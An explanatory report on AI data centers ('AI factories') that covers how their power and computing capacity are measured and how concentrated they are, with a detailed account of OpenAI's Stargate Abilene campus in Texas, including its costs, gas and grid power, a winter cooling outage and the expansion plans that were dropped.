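# AI factories and gigawatt-scale data centers: growth, concentration and exposure to attack and outage

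## What an AI factory is and why its chips sit together

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. An AI factory is a data center built to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of its equipment is AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The largest of these sites each hold several hundred thousand chips, cost tens of billions of dollars and can draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average.

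The phrase "AI factory" comes from the industry itself. In a keynote speech on 22 March 2022, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, compared the AI data center to a refinery that takes in raw data and puts out intelligence. He said companies were "manufacturing intelligence and operating giant AI factories", according to Caulfield's *Keynote Wrap-Up* on Nvidia's own blog. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA* (2022), a trade-press report from the same day, used the phrase in its first sentence.

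Nvidia has since defined the term in *What Is an AI Factory?* as "a specialized computing infrastructure designed to create value from data". The product is intelligence, which Nvidia measures in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. This definition is sales copy, and it doesn't specify a size, which matters here. Nvidia allows for AI factories on a customer's own premises, in the cloud or both, so a few cabinets in a hospital basement could qualify.

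Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of large AI sites, has a better definition of the physical object. It defines an AI data center as a collection of buildings that are near each other, share a hardware owner or an operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. "Near" has no hard limit, but the rule of thumb is less than 10 km. So a million chips reported at "one site" may be spread across a dozen halls several kilometers apart. A fire in one hall would leave the others standing, but a failure of their shared power supply might shut them all down.

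OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wants people to call data centers "compute campuses". A company spokesperson argued that the phrase better describes what the infrastructure is for, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI considers rebranding data centers to 'AI compute campuses'*, which relies on reporting by Axios. According to the headline of Hale's *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (2026), the company is trying to win people over. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI used the term in the title of its Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, a policy document it announced in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*.

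### What stands on the site

The chips sit in servers, and the servers sit in racks. At Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs a campus for OpenAI, each rack in the first building holds 72 Nvidia chips and each of the eight buildings holds about 60,000, according to The Independent's *OpenAI and Oracle show off Stargate AI data center in Texas*. The newspaper calls these chips GB200s, but a GB200 is a module that carries two B200 processors, and the 72 chips in a rack are B200s. Confusing the two can make a count wrong by a factor of two, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Google fills its sites with its own processors, called TPUs, and Amazon uses its own Trainium chips.

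The AI chips work alongside ordinary processors, memory, storage and two layers of network. Nvidia sells a very fast link, NVLink, for groups of chips that must behave almost like one machine, and slower, longer-range equipment (InfiniBand or Ethernet) to connect the groups. In an Nvidia rack of the kind used at Abilene, the rest of the computing equipment uses roughly three-quarters of a watt for every watt used by the AI chips.

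Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, and the cooling equipment is so large that some of it sits on the roof or on the ground beside the building. At Abilene, water circulates in a closed loop after a first fill of a million gallons from the city's supply. AI data centers also have rows of backup generators outside, usually diesel, and a substation that lowers high-voltage grid power to a voltage the site can use. Some companies add gas turbines so they can open before the grid connection is ready. Epoch AI's researchers look for the combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation to tell an AI data center from a warehouse.

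### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

The usual measure of such a site is electrical capacity, and much confusion comes from the fact that there are two versions of it. IT power is the capacity that the computing hardware needs. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, cooling and other losses included. The ratio between them is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

facility power = IT power × PUE

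Engineers usually quote PUE as an average over a year. For capacity, Epoch AI uses the peak value, which is a little higher because cooling uses the most power on hot afternoons. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a particular site.

Abilene had about 824 MW of IT power in November 2026, which is about 1,150 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4, or about 990 MW at 1.2. Whether it counts as a gigawatt site therefore depends on whether one means IT or facility power, and on a PUE that outsiders have to assume. Companies do not always make clear which kind of power they are quoting. When OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treated the figure as IT power but left a 10% chance that it meant the whole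 facility.

Both measures describe operational capacity, the power a site can draw today. Companies often announce planned capacity, the power a site should be able to draw when finished, which can be years away. Actual consumption is lower than either because some chips are idle or awaiting repair. Epoch AI estimates that average use is 60 to 80% of operational capacity.

A site's power is a poor guide to how much computing it can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. The common unit for computing capacity is the H100-equivalent. The H100 is a chip that Huang introduced in the same 2022 speech, and on paper it can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI training. Another chip's value in H100-equivalents is its own 8-bit figure divided by that of the H100. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026)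 gives the example of Google's seventh-generation TPU, which comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures theoretical peak speed and leaves out memory, the network between chips, and how well the software keeps the chips busy.

A B200 in its rack accounts for about 2,090 watts of IT power and counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. At that rate, Abilene's 824 MW would power about 394,000 chips, or about 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure for the site is 1,019,000. The two calculations share most of their assumptions, so their agreement is not an independent check, but the calculation does show how the published figure can be derived.

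### How outsiders measure a site

Few owners publish what they have installed, so most figures for individual sites are estimates. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and older databases. It then buys satellite images, ideally with a resolution of 30 cm, and searches local government records for permits. Air-quality permits, which diesel generators need, are especially useful because the applications often list the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner.

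The estimate itself usually starts from heat. The researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and the fans on each, and feed this into a statistical model that they fitted to the specifications of several hundred commercial cooling products. The model gives a capacity per unit, and then:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant also has to remove. The researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one Google building in Nebraska, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. Converting the plant's water flow from a permit into megawatts gave almost exactly the same number.

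Where the owner has disclosed the number and type of chips, a second and more reliable method is to multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip and add 14% for the remaining IT equipment. Where several kinds of evidence exist, the researchers compare them. For Abilene, six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

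According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be double or half what Epoch AI's model predicts. Where another figure was available for comparison, the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of it, but this somewhat overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data. Overall, Epoch AI claims that an estimate of IT power lies within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. (This factor is unrelated to the PUE of 1.4.) For Abilene, that gives a range of about 590 to 1,150 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size, and they had to correct it.

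The method cannot detect everything. Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious fans from above, and the contracts that determine who rents a given hall are often secret. It also misses smaller sites. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covers 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. But Epoch has looked hardest for the biggest sites, so it is much less likely to have missed a very large site than a hundred-megawatt hall.

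### The largest sites in November 2026

On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the campus that Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as the largest, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (many sources still call the company xAI), followed with 946 MW, and Abilene had 824 MW. By the end of November, the estimate for Colossus 2 had risen to 1,246 MW, which put it first. The table gives the later figures, and its last column is calculated by simple division.

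| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

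Each figure in this table could be off by a factor of 1.4, so the order of neighboring sites is uncertain. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle could easily swap places in power. Colossus 2's lead in computing capacity is more certain, and it held even in early November, when New Carlisle still drew more electricity. The last column shows why. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2, which has about two-thirds the speed of an H100 and yields some 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the B200 yields about 1,200. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a more extreme case. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 170 MW of IT power and only 81,000 H100-equivalents, or under 500 per megawatt, so a ranking by power greatly overstates Huawei's relative computing capacity.

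According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, and the largest site now under construction, Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,260 MW of IT power in 2028.

### How much sits in one place

Large numbers alone do not show concentration. A million chips on one campus would be a small matter if the world had a billion. It has far fewer, and for one date the division is possible. In March 2026 New Carlisle was the largest site by computing capacity, at about 0.69 million H100-equivalents. Against this, Epoch AI sets 20.2 million sold worldwide up to the end of 2025:

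0.69 ÷ 20.2 ≈ 3.4%

The two dates differ because chips take time to install, and Epoch AI assumes a lag of three months between sale and use. If some of the 20.2 million were not yet installed, the real share was higher. The site estimate is also uncertain by a factor of about 1.3 for record holders, which alone gives a range of 2.6 to 4.4%. A fair estimate of the share is 3 to 4%.

Colossus 2's share of the world's capacity in November can only be estimated roughly, from power, because the March total is out of date and would exaggerate the share. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had 15.7 GW of IT power in total, and Colossus 2 had about 8% of it. If those sites are 46% of the world's capacity, Colossus 2 had a little under 4%, or between 2 and 6% given the uncertainty about coverage. The true share is probably a bit above the middle of that range, because the calculation mixes power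 with computing and the chips at Colossus 2 are among the more efficient. The same calculation gives around 13% for the five sites in the table combined.

No single site holds a large part of the world's AI computing, though ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Their chips are spread over many sites, so destroying one campus would leave most of any owner's fleet intact.

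A single developer's computing capacity can be concentrated at a few sites. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total at somewhat over a million. The total ranges from 1.1 to 1.3 million depending on the assumed mix of chips, so the Indiana campus held 36 to 42% of it. A second Amazon campus, in Mississippi, held another 200,000 and probably served Anthropic too. If so, the two campuses held more than half of Anthropic's capacity. These figures are somewhat doubtful because the total rests largely on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity for its own investors.

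OpenAI was much less concentrated at that date. Abilene had about 0.25 million of OpenAI's roughly 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 14%. Abilene has since grown fourfold, but its current share can't be calculated from the end-2025 total because it also depends on how fast the rest of OpenAI's rented capacity grew. SpaceXAI is probably the most concentrated. Its two known sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, have about 0.28 million and 1.48 million H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 holds about five-sixths of their combined capacity. SpaceXAI rents part of that capacity to Anthropic and others, so one accident there would affect more than one developer.

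Google, by contrast, has spread its chips across many sites. At the end of May 2026, Epoch AI's data showed thirteen Google sites in operation. None had more than about 0.31 million H100-equivalents, and the largest had under a fifth of the total. Some of the sites are close together, with Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs in one metropolitan area, but the spread is still striking for a company that trains frontier models. Google's chips may become more concentrated, since Epoch AI expects its Goodnight site in Texas to reach 2 million H100-equivalents by late 2027.

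### Reasons for one large site

The technical reason to keep the chips of a training cluster close together is that they must repeatedly exchange results. Engineers divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates its portion, then exchanges results with the others before the next step can begin, and this repeats for weeks. The expensive chips sit idle while results travel, and short, fast links reduce that idle time. Engineers can connect distant campuses into one cluster, as Microsoft is doing with Fairwater, but in June 2026 Epoch AI called the practice uncommon and knew of demonstrations only below the frontier scale.

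This reason applies to large training runs, so it is unclear how much of the clustering it explains. A model that answers users' questions can run on a small group of chips, and thousands of such groups can work in different states without exchanging results. Much research consists of small experiments that don't need a giant cluster either. A site with a million H100-equivalents may well be running many unrelated jobs at once, and Epoch AI cautions that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster. Google's thirteen sites suggest that a leading developer can manage without a single giant campus, or at least could until 2026.

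The other reasons concern construction and apply whatever the chips are used for. One large site needs one main grid connection, one negotiation with a utility and one set of air, water and building permits from one local government. Its land, roads, security and construction crews also serve more halls. These advantages are inferred, and the savings are hard to estimate, but Epoch AI's cost model gives an upper bound on those from cheaper construction. It assigns $38 billion to each gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The chips cost the same wherever they are, so if one big site cut the $12 billion by a tenth, the owner would save $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or about 3% of the total.

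Saving time may be worth more. If, for illustration, the hardware for one gigawatt lasts five years, it loses over $5 billion in value a year whether or not it runs. Opening three months sooner would then be worth about as much as that 10% saving on construction. This is one reason to expect companies to build wherever power is available first, and to put as much there as the connection allows.

### Pressures the other way

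Power also limits how large a site can be. A utility that can supply 100 MW to a new customer within a year or two may fall far short of 2,000 MW, so a developer who insists on one campus may have to build its own supply. In Milam County, Texas, OpenAI's partner SB Energy plans to pay for new generation and storage to cover most of the campus's needs, according to OpenAI's *Stargate Community*. Building new supply adds cost and delay, and past some size it is quicker to build elsewhere.

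Local opposition has grown quickly. Tom's Hardware cites a survey by the property company Redfin in which 47% of Americans opposed a new data center in their community. At least 19 Michigan municipalities moved to restrict such projects after a $16 billion OpenAI and Oracle campus went ahead over local objections, and Amazon dropped plans for four data centers in northern Virginia. On 3 November 2026, voters in several US jurisdictions approved bans or limits. Two days later, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of power for its future campuses, publish its construction plans and stop asking public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres*.

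Local opposition could as easily concentrate the chips as scatter them. Splitting a gigawatt campus into ten smaller sites means getting the consent of ten communities instead of one, so a company that has found a welcoming county has reason to keep building there.

Splitting an AI factory among several sites makes a total loss much less likely but leaves the average loss unchanged. Suppose that each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, independently of the others. An owner with all its chips on one site loses 1% of them in an average year. An owner with its chips divided equally among four sites also loses 1% on average, because each site is four times less to lose but there are four of them. However, the chance of losing everything in the same year falls from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million, while the chance of losing at least a quarter rises from 1% to almost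 4%. Splitting adds construction and communication costs, so it isn't worthwhile for a developer that cares only about the average loss, but it is a very good trade for one that could survive losing a quarter of its capacity but not all of it.

That arithmetic assumes that the four sites fail independently and that the chance of losing a site does not depend on its size. Neither assumption is safe. Storms and grid failures affect whole regions, and sites that share a grid can go down together. Of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, 15 are in Texas, 7 in Ohio and 7 in Virginia. The second assumption is roughly reasonable for fires, but an attacker chooses the target, and a campus with 40% of one company's computing is more attractive than one with 10%. Concentration may therefore raise the probability of a loss from an attack as well as its size.

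## Stargate Abilene: a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas

Stargate Abilene is a campus of eight data center buildings in Abilene, Texas. It is the first site of Stargate, a program under which OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers. Construction began in mid-2024, and Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings were in use by November 2026. Abilene is unusually well documented for a site of its size, partly because Oracle reports on it to investors. The site has already had an outage that lasted several days.

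### Who does what

Lancium, a Texas energy company, owns the site's 1,000 acres, according to Lockwood, a researcher who keeps public notes on large computing sites. Lancium also arranged the connection to the Texas grid. Crusoe, a developer that started out in cryptocurrency mining, designs and builds the data centers. Oracle leases them, buys the chips and runs them as part of its cloud service, and OpenAI uses the computing power. A $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure funded the campus, according to Fierce Network's *Crusoe starts phase 2 of 1.2 GW AI data center build*.

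Microsoft was nearly a fifth company in the chain. Oracle first planned to lease it the site, and Microsoft would have supplied the computing to OpenAI, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*. Stargate, which President Trump announced in January 2025, let OpenAI deal with Oracle directly.

If a fire destroyed a building, the joint venture would lose the building, Oracle would lose the chips and OpenAI would lose the computing capacity. The city also has a stake, because Crusoe expects the eight buildings to bring in up to 32% of what Abilene budgeted for property tax revenue in 2025.

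### The buildings, one by one

The first building went from bare land to use in about 16 months. Crusoe's crews began clearing the ground at the end of May 2024, Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025, and Crusoe (2025) announced on 30 September that the first phase was running. Crusoe advertises that it energized the first two buildings, meaning it switched on their power, in under a year. Installing 50,000 chips in a building takes more time, and Epoch AI allowed three months for it.

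The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Each building adds 103 MW of IT power and about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200).

| Buildings | In use from | Total IT power (MW) | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | 103 | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 206 | A date in a state filing and satellite images |
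| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | 412 | A satellite image and an Oracle post, plus an assumed lag |
| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | 618 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | 824 | The pace of earlier buildings |

The companies have confirmed only part of this. The firmest evidence is from 10 September 2026, when Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. He put them at 618 MW, or 75% of the total, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That is 103 MW per building, so the uncertainty about Abilene's power is now much smaller than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI gives for its estimates in general. Magouyrk gave no delivery date, so Epoch AI uses the date of the call, and buildings 5 and 6 may have opened some weeks earlier. Epoch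 AI also assumes that "delivered" means the chips were installed and ready to use, which is reasonable because Oracle owns the chips and not the buildings.

In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI mistakenly counted the third and fourth buildings as operational because they looked finished in satellite images, though a building can look finished for weeks before its chips are running. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which is only two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its date for the next two to late May, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

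Oracle's delivery figures allow a check on the revised dates. By its report for the quarter that ended in November 2025, Oracle had delivered more than 96,000 chips to Abilene, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*. It delivered another 131,000 in the quarter from June to August 2026. Magouyrk said this was 1.9 times the previous quarter's volume, so the previous quarter's was about 69,000. Then:

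96,000 + 69,000 + 131,000 = 296,000

Six buildings with 50,000 chips each would hold 300,000. The sum omits the winter quarter, for which there is no figure here, but it leaves little room for deliveries in those months. It also supports 50,000 chips per building rather than the 60,000 that The Independent reported. At the end of May the total was only about 165,000, and four full buildings would have held 200,000, so the fourth building was probably still filling up in June.

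Epoch AI extrapolated the date for the last two buildings from the progress of building 3. In late March 2026, building 8 looked roughly as building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI reckoned that building 3 had needed seven more months from that point, which put building 8's date in early November. But by Epoch AI's own revised date, building 3 needed eight months, which would put building 8 in late November. On 20 November Oracle was still describing the campus as nearly complete, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Early November therefore looks a few weeks too early, and Abilene may have had 618 MW in use for most of that month instead of 824 MW.

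The second phase fell behind the developer's original schedule. Crusoe (2025) announced the last six buildings in March of that year and expected to finish them in mid-2026. A year later, its target was the end of 2026. Epoch AI's forecast for the last two buildings also moved back, from July to November.

According to Magouyrk, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, at Abilene. The campus was still unfinished, with at most six buildings in use by then. Crusoe designed the completed campus to connect hundreds of thousands of chips in a single network, so one training run could in principle use several buildings at once. This helps with training, but such a run can also stall when one building fails.

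### What it cost

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of each building at $3.9 billion and that of the whole campus at $31.2 billion. For 824 MW, that is the same $38 million per MW of IT power as in Epoch AI's general cost model. The cost per chip is:

$31.2 billion ÷ 400,000 chips = $78,000 per chip

This figure includes each chip's share of everything else on the site. In the model, about $53,000 of it is for servers and networks, and the other $25,000 is for land, buildings and utility works.

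Epoch AI calculated Abilene's total from the model's average rate rather than Oracle's accounts, so the total's accuracy depends on that average. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* uses the same rate to estimate $32.5 billion for another Texas site, at 857 MW.

Epoch AI's average of $12 million per MW may be too low here. At that rate, the land, buildings and utility works would have cost about $9.9 billion, while the joint venture is worth $15 billion. According to Lockwood's notes, the first two buildings cost around $3.4 billion to develop, or about $16 million per MW. If the full $15 billion went into buildings and power, and Epoch AI is right about the servers, the campus cost about $36 billion, or $91,000 per chip. But the headline size of a joint venture can also include interest and reserves, so $31 billion to $36 billion is a fair range.

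### Gas and grid

Abilene draws power from the Texas grid, which ERCOT manages, and from a gas-fired power plant on the campus. Local wind farms were one reason for choosing the site. In March 2025, Crusoe planned a 1.2 GW grid connection, with gas turbines as backup. Oracle has also described the gas plant as backup, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026). But when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited in 2025, he said, "We're burning gas to run this data center."

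Both descriptions can be right if the plant's role changed over time. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reports in *Stargate Abilene* that the 360 MW plant took 13 months to build and was finished in January 2026. The first two buildings need about 300 MW including cooling, so the plant could in principle have powered both. Cleanview thinks the turbines may have been the main supply for early training work and would become the backup once the full grid connection was ready. This is an inference, but it fits the dates. At full load the plant can supply only about 30% of the campus, so most of the power now has to come from the grid.

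Cleanview also points out that training a model depends less on uninterrupted power than answering users' questions does. Engineers save copies of a model as it trains and can resume from the last one after a power cut, but users notice at once when a chatbot stops. An hour's outage at Abilene would therefore do OpenAI more harm if the site were serving ChatGPT than if it were training the next model, unless another site could take over the users.

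Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines of one type, with a combined capacity of nearly 1 GW, but has not specified where it will install them. Cleanview suggests that most or all could be for Stargate Abilene. Another possible destination is the 900 MW plant that Crusoe is now building next door for Microsoft.

### The winter outage

Early in 2026, winter weather disrupted some liquid-cooling equipment at Abilene, and several buildings went offline for multiple days. Bloomberg reported this in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled as firm can't reach terms*. The date of the outage is uncertain. A storm in late January strained the Texas grid, and ERCOT's chairman said that some data centers and cryptocurrency miners voluntarily cut power use, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026). Neither account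 connects that storm to the Abilene outage, though it is an obvious possible cause.

The accounts also differ on which company's relationship with Crusoe suffered. Tom's Hardware reported that reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, drawing on the same Bloomberg report, reported that the outage had damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. Both could be true, though Oracle would have the more direct complaint because it is Crusoe's tenant.

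In reply, Oracle and Crusoe said that they were still working well together and that construction was moving quickly. Oracle then posted on X that the coverage of Abilene was "false and incorrect", that the two companies were working in lockstep and that two buildings were fully operational. The next day it added that the site was on schedule. In the passages quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, Oracle neither disputed nor explained the cooling failure.

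Only two buildings were in use that winter, according to Epoch AI's dates, so "several buildings" must mean those two, perhaps with others that Crusoe was still testing. The cold therefore stopped at most about 100,000 chips, roughly 14% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they were idle for three days, OpenAI lost under 1% of a year's work from them, which is expensive but not catastrophic. The cost of a day offline depends on the contracts and the insurance.

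The outage matters more as a sign that cold weather could stop a whole campus. Each building at Abilene has its own cooling equipment, so a broken pump or a leak should stop only that building. Cold weather affects every building at the same time, and if equipment of the same design has a weakness in the cold, all of it can fail together. Dividing the chips among eight nearby buildings then gives no protection. With all eight in use, the same failure could stop four times as many chips as were at risk in early 2026. Crusoe could reduce that risk by winterizing the equipment, and the outage gives it a strong incentive to do so.

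### The dropped expansion

From mid-2025, Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI discussed enlarging the campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. In September 2025 they announced a potential 600 MW expansion near the site. On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the plan after negotiations dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs.

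Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, wrote that the company had considered expanding Abilene but chose to put the capacity elsewhere. A source told Reuters that the capacity would come from one of the other campuses under construction, according to Newswav's *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan*. In its posts, Oracle defended the existing campus and its wider agreement to develop 4.5 GW for OpenAI, but did not settle the question of the expansion lease.

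The Information's *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion in Abilene* gave a more specific explanation. OpenAI had declined the extra space several weeks before Bloomberg's report. Oracle still planned to go ahead with a different AI customer, but then decided against it. OpenAI declined because power for the new buildings was at least a year away, and by then Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, would be on sale. OpenAI preferred to buy those chips for a different data center, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*.

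Epoch AI's figures support the timing explanation. Its estimate for the land next door, which assumes Rubin chips, is about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at the existing campus. A company with a fixed amount of power would therefore get about 1.8 times as much computing from the newer chips, and filling late-arriving buildings with Blackwell chips would have made little sense. Financing may still have mattered, since a tenant who is unsure about wanting the buildings is also likely to bargain hard over paying for them. TechRadar suggested that the winter outage could also have contributed, which is possible, but OpenAI did not cite it.

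Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit for the land and approached Meta about taking it, reportedly to keep a rival's chips out. On 27 March 2026, three weeks after the first report, Crusoe (2026) announced that Microsoft would be the tenant. Crusoe is putting up two buildings of 336 MW of IT power each, with a dedicated 900 MW power plant. It expects to energize the first building in mid-2027, which is consistent with the report that power was at least a year away. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* estimates that the buildings will come into use in September and November 2027 and cost $25.5 billion in total.

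Abilene will still reach about 2.1 GW, as originally planned, so OpenAI's decision changed who bears the risk there more than how much is at risk. OpenAI has less of its computing in one place than it would have had, but each new building will hold far more computing capacity than an old one. Epoch AI projects about 738,000 H100-equivalents in the first Microsoft building, or 72% of the total in all eight Stargate buildings. A fire confined to one building would put about $3.9 billion of property at risk in an older building and about $12.7 billion in a Microsoft building.

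### The seven US sites

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a review from 17 April, counted seven Stargate sites in five US states, with a combined planned facility power of over 9 GW. The program also has sites abroad, including one in Abu Dhabi. When finished, the American sites could power the equivalent of 20 million H100s, roughly the world's total AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Only Abilene was in use at the time of the review.

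| Site | Planned facility power (GW) | Chip owner | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Oracle | Grid and on-site gas |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Oracle | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Oracle | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SoftBank | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Oracle | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Oracle | Grid |
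| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | SoftBank | Grid |

Epoch AI put Abilene's capacity in use at 0.6 GW, but five days later corrected the figure to about 0.3 GW. It projected that five of the other six sites would be completed in the last quarter of 2028. It gave no completion date for the sixth, Lordstown, which is mainly a server factory.

Although the program has sites as far apart as Michigan and New Mexico, nearly half of its planned power is in Texas, and about a third is at two sites near Abilene. The second, in Shackelford County, is about 20 km from the first. Vantage, a data center developer, is putting up ten buildings there with 140 MW of IT power each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects a cost of $53 billion, with the first building in use in August 2027 and the last in November 2028. Oracle may be faster than that. In November 2026 it described the campus as fully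 permitted and expected to hand over its first Vera Rubin racks within weeks, though it is not clear that those racks are for Shackelford.

The two campuses are 20 km apart, so a fire or explosion at one would not reach the other. They also have different developers, so a flaw in one company's cooling design need not appear in the other's. But the same cold front would cover both within hours. Both also burn gas from the same region, and extreme cold raises demand for gas and electricity together. Counting Microsoft's buildings, the area within about 20 km of Abilene will have about 4.1 GW of facility power, with some $110 billion of buildings and chips on Epoch AI's estimates.

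Oracle is to own the chips at five of the seven sites, and those five have about 85% of the planned power. If Oracle ran short of money, construction could slow in four states at once. Investors worried about this in 2026. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital investment from June to August, more than its operations brought in. In November it raised $20 billion, half in stock and half in debt, and then declared that its contract with OpenAI was fully funded, counting credit from its suppliers.

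OpenAI's plans have also moved toward larger sites since Epoch AI's review. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that in August 2026 the company leased a planned 10 GW campus from SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary building the Milam County site. If SB Energy builds all of it, the campus will have more power than the seven sites in the table combined.

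### Delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin

The largest of the seven sites, Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has run into the most trouble. STACK Infrastructure, which belongs to Blue Owl, is building the campus, and the plan has grown to 2.45 GW. The site is planned to run on fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it, so it needs a gas pipeline and a state air quality permit before it can run any chips.

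On 24 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer of a New Mexico data center a notice of force majeure. A force majeure clause excuses a party from its contractual obligations when events outside its control interfere. Oracle wanted to be able to delay its payments if the campus missed its 2028 target date, not to leave the deal, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*. Oracle said the project was on schedule, and Blue Owl said its financial commitments had not changed. Oracle later added that such notices do not by themselves establish a delay, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD*. That is correct under contract law, since a tenant can reserve a right it never uses, but a tenant that was sure of the date would have little reason to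 send the notice.

The news since then has mostly been bad for the project. The company building the pipeline moved its opening to February 2027. The state's Supreme Court had lifted a stay on the air permit a week before the notice (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*), but in October Oracle announced a revised design for the fuel cell plant. The revision would cut emissions by about 35%, and it also gave regulators new plans to examine. Lawyers for the state's Environment Department called the application "not ready for primetime".

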